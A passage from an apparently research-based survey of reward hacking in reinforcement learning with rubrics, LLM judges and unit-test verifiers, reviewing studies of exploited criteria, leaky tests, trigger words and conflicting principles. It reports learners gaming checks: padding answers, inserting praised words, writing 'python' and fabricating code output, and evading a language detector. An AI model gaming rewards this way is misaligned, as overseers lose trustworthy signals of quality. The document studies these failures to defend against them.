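All these percentages depend heavily on the model that checks the attacks. For one set of 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, Qin and colleagues changed only the checking model and kept the same rubrics, attacks and judge's scores. The share of rubrics found to be exploited was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged, plus many more. Those extra flags may be wrong, because all three models used the same certificates, and some of the prepared honest answers turned out to violate their own certificates. Still, the true rate could be much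 higher than the table suggests, and nobody has checked whether another checker would rank the generators in the same order.

The benchmark also relies on an attacker that has read the rubric and been told to exploit it, and it trains no model. In a smaller test without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard questions without seeing the rubric. For 13 questions, at least one answer was honest, and the generated rubric always scored an honest answer highest. For the other five, no answer was honest. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore led to a violation in 28% of cases, compared with 44% for a random pick, so the rubrics were useful despite their faults. But choosing among five answers tests a rubric far less than training does, because training runs for hundreds of steps, each of which builds on whatever scored well before.

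### Training with a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics. In some runs, the judge applying the rubrics was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and error-prone. In others, it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger judges on 92% of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

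Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the learner had newly earned credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

This isolates judge error, because the rubric is the same for both sides.

| Questions | Training judge | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
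| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in about 10% of its medical verdicts on answers from the untrained model. The exploitation rate is higher partly because it counts only new credits, but its rise during training shows that the learner moved toward answers the judge wrongly credited. The rate rose in the same way on medical questions for two larger learners, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

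The judge gave false credit in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a statement that was only roughly on topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many. A criterion that requires two things is risky even if both requirements are correct, because the judge may give credit to an answer that meets only one.

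With the weak judge, the medical learner's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score was still rising at the last checkpoint when the strong judge was used.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with the newer Qwen3-8B. They again used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, reaching 72%. By step 600, Claude's score on science questions had fallen more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The two studies share authors, a source of rubrics and a weak judge,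 so they are not fully independent.

### Better scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a good judge is enough. They had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions, but without it, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78%.

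The panel also rated the answers on a seven-point scale without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell less in the science run with the strong judge, where the trained model won 38% of the comparisons.

The rubrics' weighting may explain why the answers became much longer and contained more false claims. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer met by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked whether a statement was true or something unwanted was absent. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing everything it might get wrong. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share for the other criteria fell from 52%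 to 50%.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't retrain the learner with rebalanced rubrics. The judges were also all language models, and human readers might have minded the extra length less. Rubrics written by people can have the same imbalance. Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, and 76% of the weight is on criteria that reward a response for including something. A rising HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that a learner has avoided this problem.

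### One known bias at a time

In ordinary training it is hard to tell which flaw a learner has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a single known flaw to the judge:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if the answer shows a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets. They defined the onset of hacking as the step at which the rates of both the bonus and the feature had passed set thresholds.

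Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start early when the feature already appeared in good answers. Phrases of blessing were about as common in successful medical answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the learner exploited them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and hacking didn't start until step 460. In the other two runs, the learner hadn't exploited the feature by the end, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance. This fits the ivermectin calculation, in which a false criterion has no effect until some answer satisfies it.

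The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Rubric training raised the score to 47.4, but with the bonus for self-praise added, it fell to 36.1. One consistent error can therefore outweigh the benefit of an otherwise useful rubric. The researchers chose both the flaw and its strength, so the experiment can't show how often real judges have flaws this simple.

### Knowing when to stop

Quality often rises before it falls, so stopping training near the peak would avoid much of the harm. The training reward doesn't reveal the peak, because it keeps rising even as quality falls. Repeated grading by a strong judge works but is expensive.

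Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. The learner writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then calculates how probable the learner would find the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the learner comes to answer without seeing the rubric as it would if it could see it. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It can't be used to detect errors in the rubric, because a learner that had fully absorbed a false criterion would also have a small gap.

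Wang, Hao and colleagues instead had an agent search the training logs for suspicious changes in the answers. The agent saw the answers, the scores and the rubrics but not the hidden flaw. Its best version located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average across the six runs, and its largest error was 82 steps.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric dropout, a method by Yang, Guo and colleagues, keeps the rubric unchanged but ignores a newly chosen random part of it at each step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds almost no computation.

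Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points spread evenly over ten criteria. If training drops each criterion with probability f, both leads shrink on average to 10(1 − f). Their variance is

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ (lead on each criterion)²

At f = 0.5, both answers have an average lead of 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first answer and 1.6 for the second. The first answer loses its whole lead in half the steps, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a less reliable reward. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout helps, but they haven't shown that it is the actual mechanism.

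The table shows Claude's average score for the learner's answers between steps 400 and 600.

| Learner | Questions | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
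| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, the largest trained model lost 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were nearly the same. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. But finding that peak required a judge that costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

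Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective, much as near-copies of a labeling function distort a vote. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and training drops each criterion independently half the time, the requirement disappears in only about a quarter of the steps. Block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which raised Claude's scores further for both subjects and all three sizes. But dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to slightly below the score without dropout, presumably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

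Dropout can't correct a false criterion. The ivermectin attack earned full marks on all seven criteria, so it would still earn full marks if dropout removed some of them. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the generator left out.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first tries to find the criteria missing from a generated rubric. In its example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name.

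The system starts with an ordinary generated rubric and has an attacker write an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks, a separate quality judge decides whether the defect is real and important. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if it makes the flawed answer lose points and a reviewer finds that it preserves the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

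The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On average, unrevised rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 70.1% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%, and on two of the nine test sets it fell below that of the unrevised rubrics. The researchers suspect that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalize good answers.

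The rubrics also made better rewards. The researchers trained three learners on rubrics for 2,000 user questions and had GPT-4.1 compare their answers with those of a reference model. The table shows the learners' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

| Learner | Before training | Unrevised rubrics | Best earlier method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
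| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

Even the unrevised rubrics helped all three learners, which supports using rubrics as rewards in general. RubricArmor scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons across these and other tests, though its lead for the strongest learner was small enough to be due to chance. Some gains remained after the length correction, which suggests that the learners didn't just write longer answers. But the researchers didn't track whether quality and reward diverged during training, so the evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking is indirect.

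RubricArmor and dropout address different errors, and neither paper tests the two together. Dropout makes it harder to gain from any single criterion, including one that the judge misreads. RubricArmor adds what the rubric lacks, but it requires many calls to a language model for each question. Its attacks search for bad answers that get full marks, so they can miss criteria that wrongly penalize good answers. *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for such criteria by scoring real attempts with the rubric. When many attempts fail the same criterion, it re-examines the evidence to decide whether the attempts or the criterion is wrong.

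For the ivermectin rubric, RubricArmor's attacker would probably find the 0.0% answer, since Claude Opus did. The repair would then depend on whether the quality judge detects the error of inferring a probability of zero from missing trials. *MetaRubric* (2026) builds a similar check into training by including support from the evidence in the reward and revising criteria in response to the learner's errors. These checks also rely on language models, and in the experiment by Qin and colleagues, three recent models disagreed in 21 of 45 cases on whether an answer violated its certificate.

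## Faulty automatic checkers in reinforcement learning

For some tasks, an ordinary program can score the learner's work instead of a judge model, which has to interpret every criterion in a rubric. The program may compare the learner's final answer with an answer key, check that the answer has the required format, or run the learner's code on unit tests, which are sample inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should return. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

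A verifier that runs a fixed set of tests gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, so its errors are systematic. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. One test might require 9 for the list 3, 9, 4. A program that starts with zero as its largest number so far passes this test and every other test with only positive numbers, but it wrongly returns 0 for the list −5, −2. If all the tests use only positive numbers, the verifier is too permissive and accepts this program every time. A language model writing the tests could also write a false one that requires −5 for the list −5, −2, because −5 is farther from zero. A correct program returns −2 and fails that test every time.

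*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. When rule-based answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers, for example because the answer key has "1/2" and the model being trained wrote "0.5". The review cites an audit by Xu and colleagues in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. Unit tests tend to accept wrong programs, but tests written by language models can reject correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to fix ones that let wrong programs pass, 61.9% of the extra tests rejected the known correct solution.

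### Why the pattern matters more than the rate

Consider a checker that passes wrong answers 20% of the time and fails right ones 10% of the time, purely by chance. A right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. A perfect checker would give a gap of 1, and this one gives

gap = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7

Right answers still get higher rewards on average, so training moves the model toward them, but with a weaker signal. If half the answers in a large GRPO group are right, a perfect checker results in an advantage of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. With this checker, the averages are about +0.7 and −0.7. The gap between these averages reaches zero only when the two error rates add up to 1. If they add up to more than 1, training favors wrong answers.

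The formula doesn't account for all the harm that random errors do. Gupta and Joshi cite a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues in which two runs had the same gap of 0.3. The learner scored 16.0 when the checker mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting incorrect ones, compared with 20.8 with a perfect checker. They also cite Lv and colleagues, whose Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the gap was still 0.4.

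Suppose the checker is perfect except that it always passes one kind of wrong answer, giving it a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. If a learner writes eight programs for the largest-number task, one might be correct, four might start at zero and pass anyway, and three might fail. The average reward is 0.625, and each passing program has an advantage of +0.77. Training therefore raises the probability of the faulty program four times for each time it raises that of the correct one. If the faulty program is easier to produce, it can replace the correct one. Once all eight programs in a group pass, their advantages are all zero, and training on that group no longer moves the learner toward the correct program.

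Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general version of this feedback. Let p be the share of answers the checker accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The odds that an accepted answer is wrong, on a logarithmic scale, then change at the rate

p(1 − p) · (leakage + q · d²)

where d measures how differently wrong and right accepted answers change the learner's parameters. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q, so accepted errors can feed their own growth. Leakage is positive if the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more. It can also be negative. A learner that gets better at handling negative numbers in other tasks may stop starting its search at zero, even though the tests for this task never penalize it.

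### Tests and reward code from language models

Most recent systems use a language model for only part of the checker. In *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes test inputs, programs that generate more inputs, and a validator that rejects inputs the task doesn't allow. Up to eight programs written by people produce the expected outputs, and the system uses these outputs only if two of the programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) keeps only problems with a known correct solution. Such a solution would prevent the false test about −5 and −2 because it would supply the correct answer.

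The language model in HardTestGen also writes some reward code. For 25.4% of the problems, comparing text isn't enough, for instance because the items of a set may appear in any order, so the model writes a function that decides whether two outputs are equivalent. An error in that function could make it accept a wrong output or reject a right one in every test for the problem. No experiment appears to have isolated how such errors affect the model being trained.

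If a language model also writes the expected outputs, a wrong test may do little harm. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a system called CURE, observes that wrong tests rarely favor wrong programs. Suppose a test requires 17 where the right output is 15. Correct programs fail, but most faulty programs return some other number and fail too, so the test favors neither. This no longer holds when many tests are wrong or when a task has only two possible outputs. If the right answer is "yes" and the test requires "no", every program that wrongly returns "no" passes.

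CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests, but the reward in its main version still relies partly on trusted unit tests, as *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a separate model to write tests that make another model's programs fail. The test writer's reward depends on both the validity and the difficulty of its tests. Too much weight on validity encourages trivial tests, and too little risks incorrect ones.

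*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares five sets of tests by training Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 3,300 programming problems. For the paper's own set, RobustTests, a language model first writes programs that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, then writes new inputs meant to expose those programs' faults. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs, and the system keeps a test only if it catches at least one faulty program. The table shows the trained model's scores on two sets of programming problems.

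| Tests used as the reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a language model | 65.75 | 35.41 |
| HardTests | 65.25 | 35.65 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 35.56 |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21 | 36.43 |
| RobustTests | 68.39 | 38.50 |

Zhang and colleagues warn that directly written tests often violate the problem's constraints and so mislead the learner. Yet these tests did about as well as HardTests and CodeContests+, which use generated validators to screen out invalid inputs. This result is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' report that higher-quality tests improved reinforcement learning. Either the invalid tests did little harm, or the other sets had faults that offset their advantage. RobustTests did better mainly because of its choice of tests, since the learner still scored 67.84 on LiveCodeBench without the special reward.

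That reward gives partial credit so that a few false tests don't remove the training signal. A program gets 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction it passes. If two of 200 tests are false, a correct program passes 198 and gets 0.099, while a faulty one that passes 150 gets 0.075. An all-or-nothing reward would give both zero. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even this small difference yields advantages of +1 and −1 in a group split evenly between the two programs. But a wrong program that passes all 200 tests, including the two false ones, still gets 1.1, far more than the correct program.

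### Errors added on purpose

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested which errors do the most damage by adding errors of their own design, one at a time, to an exact checker. They trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, for up to 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the exact checker, both models improved from about 20% correct answers to about 90%.

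| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

A model whose learning is delayed eventually reaches about the same accuracy as it would with an exact checker. Systematic rejection caused only a delay in these experiments because the models could avoid what triggered it. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. But if a checker rejected every answer in some subject, the model couldn't avoid the error and would learn nothing about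 that subject.

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% with the trigger word "python". The learner rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. The learner rewarded for "python" wrote code that it had no way to run, then made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage:

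C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain trigger t

The true advantage comes from the exact checker, so C is positive if answers with the trigger are better than the rest of their group. In experiments with many three-token triggers, those that were common at the start led to collapse if C was negative and to a plateau if C was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to die out before they mattered.

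A checker with a lower error rate can lead to worse training results. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right number, training reached a plateau. The researchers then halved this range by accepting errors on one side only. The checker initially made fewer mistakes, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that errors on one side push the learner toward consistently guessing too high or too low.

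### Test suites with natural gaps

These triggers were artificial and worked on every question, whereas the gaps in real unit tests differ from task to task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps in an experiment whose main analyses were fixed in advance. One group of models trained on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, using the roughly three human-written tests per task that came with it. The other group trained with about 105 automatically generated tests per task from EvalPlus, a project that has a language model propose starting inputs. The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Its training ran for 400 steps on 250 tasks and was repeated with five random seeds.

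The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But learners trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat during training. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also showed no meaningful difference on new tasks.

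These errors were systematic and rewarded wrong programs, but they didn't cause a collapse. The models also didn't seem to discover new ways to pass during training, since the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category of error, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests why the damage stayed small. A fault that passes the tests for one task usually fails the tests for another, so no single habit was rewarded on every task the way "python" was. A larger model trained for longer might still find such a habit.

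The larger suite wasn't perfect either. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others may have failed because of faults in the generated tests. Replacing a small suite written by people with a large automatic one can therefore reduce the number of missed bugs but cause more correct programs to be rejected.

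### Errors measured against an exact standard

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations, where a checker can easily reward the wrong property. The model being trained reads a request from a software agent, such as one to send data outside a company, and explains why a security policy allows or blocks it. Each request has ten features, with 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can check them all and find every smallest set of features that determines the decision. The true score is high if the explanation names the features that matter and no others.

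The researchers made seven kinds of faulty checker, six written entirely as code and one that partly used a language model. They used these checkers to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, while the exact checker scored every answer without affecting training. Before training, the model had a true score of 0.731 on policies it had not seen.

| Checker used for training | Prefers the worse explanation | Final score from that checker | Final true score |
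|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Requires the cited features to be enough for the decision | 20.8% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Requires only that no relevant feature is missing | 13.2% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The second column gives the chance, measured before training, that the checker ranks the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. The checker in the second row has an obvious loophole because the full list of ten features is always enough to determine the decision, which makes a longer list safer than a precise one. In one answer late in training, the learner named eight features when three were enough.

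The checker that scored only the decision had the highest error rate but did less damage. Nearly every answer got the decision right, so the rewards were equal and the learner learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. A checker that made random mistakes about which features the answer cited weakened learning without encouraging long lists, even though at its highest noise level it ranked the worse explanation higher 30.8% of the time. Neither the language-model judge nor a checker that confused similar features did visible harm, because both usually ranked explanations in the right order.

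The loophole lowered the learner's accuracy in all ten repeat experiments, clearly in seven. The size of the drop varied, and five attempts to explain the variation failed. The type of damage is therefore better established than its amount.

### Good enough or destructive?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with MBPP's original human-written tests and reversed some of the test results at random. When they reversed the results for all of a task's answers together, the model's score stayed within 1 point of a run without these errors at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The true loss could be larger, since the 95% interval at a 20% error rate runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

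Reversing a whole group is a mild form of error. It turns every advantage A into −A, so with error rate e the average is

(1 − e) · A + e · (−A) = (1 − 2e) · A

At a 20% error rate, the learner still gets 60% of the signal. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.854. Reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Even in this study, some imperfect verifiers weren't good enough, although each judge had only one training run.

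Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematical problems with the checking program unchanged but an answer key made up of the model's own wrong answers. Earlier work had reported that a model could still improve greatly with such a key, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, training gave accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than with a correct key, and about the same as with a reward for formatting alone.

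Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a task came up, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time. The key also rewards mistakes the learner already tends to make, and the learner earned a 149% higher average reward with the wrong key than with the correct one. A language model that writes answer keys for a similar model could easily have this effect. Gupta and Joshi also resolve the apparent contradiction by separating random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors.

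The error rate also matters. With 10% of the answer key wrong, Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of only 1.5 points, close to the small losses in the other study. Their most dramatic results come from a key with no right answers. But with half the key wrong, five improved training methods, including one that corrects for a known error rate, did about as well as plain GRPO and more than 3 points worse than training with a correct key. Such corrections assume that errors don't depend on the question, but the errors in this key did.

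People's mistakes can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a set of questions with database queries that people wrote as answers, and corrected errors in 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5 to 12 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

### What the training record can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run (its questions, answers, verdicts and probabilities) is not enough to show whether the checker accepts wrong answers. They compare two situations with the same questions, learner and checker, where every accepted answer is right in the first but some are wrong in the second. The checker's verdicts are the same in both, so the records are statistically identical. Any alarm based only on the record must therefore go off equally often in both.

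Even when a checker is known to make errors, the record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. If a controller makes one group of accepted answers less likely, it may be removing errors or right answers. No controller that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking right answers, even with more data from the same checker.

The proof still allows for detecting reward hacking with knowledge that isn't in the verdicts. For example, a person who reads the largest-number programs knows that −2 is larger than −5. The log-reading agent in the previous section also used its own judgment of the answers. Moya and colleagues show that audits, which reveal whether some accepted answers are right, can support a correction that makes errors less likely and right answers more likely, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for errors. In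 their test with a language model, the correction reversed a decline in correctness.

The arithmetic experiments give a rough idea of how much outside checking might be needed. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker at one step in ten, plateaus mostly turned into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the learner often kept using the trigger, combining it with correct work.

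### Testing a checker before training

Many faults are easier to find before training. The simplest test is to run the checker on answers already known to be right or wrong. It should accept a reference solution and reject a varied set of wrong answers. Checking a reference solution would have exposed the defective repair tests mentioned at the start of this section.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compares a lenient and a strict version of the same checker and examines the answers on which they disagree. The lenient versions, which Ray deliberately made faulty, accepted 83% of wrong answers for mathematics, 87% for software commands and 56% for code. The strict versions accepted none. Ray designed both versions and the test cases, so these rates don't estimate how often real checkers fail. The comparison is still useful because each disagreement points to a missing requirement.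 For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120.

A strict checker can reject right answers if it rules out valid formats. Ray also tested two mathematical checkers based on existing software. Both accepted all 40 right answers, while the stricter one accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and the other accepted 10. But the stricter checker couldn't interpret 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for the other, so it might reject more right answers in a more varied set. A third checker, for software commands, rejected all 80 wrong answers only because it couldn't read any of them. A test of a checker therefore needs to include right answers as well as wrong ones, and to count separately the answers the checker can't read.

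Such tests predict some of what happens in training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with higher counts also had more such programs rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the rewards for such programs. But the count didn't predict harm to the trained model, which was close to zero overall. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of damage by also measuring whether a checker's scores were too high or too low, and by running a short trial to see how often all answers got the same reward.

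A checker can also pass these tests and fail later, because the learner's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a language model judged answers without an answer key. The language model rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The study didn't involve reinforcement learning, but if a learner's mistakes also become more convincing as it improves, the checker needs to be retested on the learner's newer answers.

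## Conflicting principles in behavior specifications

Unit tests can't determine whether a chatbot should explain how to open a padlock without the key. For such questions, developers write a behavior specification, a document of principles for how an assistant should respond, and a language model judges answers by those principles. Two sensible principles can favor opposite answers to the same question, and training then settles the conflict even if nobody has decided how it should be settled.

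People write the best-studied specifications, and language models only apply them. Research on these specifications therefore shows the effects of conflicting principles, but it reveals little about the effects of principles that a language model hallucinated.

### From a principle to a reward

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the approach. They wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm, one of which favors the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In the first stage, a model answers a provocative request, criticizes its answer against one randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the assistant on the rewritten answers.

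In the second stage, the assistant writes two answers to each request, and a judge model receives both answers and one randomly drawn principle. The probability the judge gives each answer, such as 80% for the first, becomes the training label. A reward model learns to score answers by training on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 in which people chose the more helpful answer. Its scores are the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful ones trained only on human judgments.

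Bai and colleagues had the impression that drawing from all 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one principle for every label. The quirks of any single principle probably average out, as in a vote among labeling functions. But when two principles really conflict, the average is a compromise that nobody may have wanted.

### What the reward model learns from a conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the usual formula that connects scores to preferences. If p is the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B, then

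p = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Solving for the difference in scores gives

score of A − score of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a woman asks how to open the padlock on her own shed. Answer A explains how, and answer B declines and recommends a locksmith. The principle "be as helpful as possible" favors A, while "be cautious" favors B. If the judge applies each principle half the time, the reward model learns a difference in reward between the answers of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. If the judge applies the helpfulness principle 70% of the time, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in favor of A.

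The 70% can result from how many principles on the list happen to favor the same option, without anyone choosing it as a policy. Bai and colleagues note that many of their 16 principles are quite similar. If three of the 16 favor B, one favors A and twelve have no bearing on the question, B wins 9/16 of the comparisons on average, and its score is 0.25 higher than A's.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a narrow majority into a nearly fixed habit. It typically maximizes the score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If A and B are the only possible answers, the best solution is

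new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(score difference / β)

If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 1, a 70–30 split in the labels in favor of answer A leads it to give A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same split raises the odds of A to about 4,800 to 1, and even a 52–48 split leads the assistant to give A 69% of the time. A 50–50 split leaves any tendency the assistant already had unchanged. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

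Bai and colleagues did see exaggerated behavior after too much training. Their assistant responded too harshly to harmful requests and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistant's answers became more extreme. They got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the padlock example, this would lower the average preference for A from 70% to 54% and the score difference from 0.85 to 0.16. The limit also weakens the signal when all the principles agree, lowering the score difference from 4.6 to 0.41 for an answer the judge prefers with 99% certainty.

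### Does the assistant inherit the priorities?

Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict and whose priorities remain after training. They used 21 principles from an Anthropic project that collected proposals from the public, and two datasets of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favored. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different answers.

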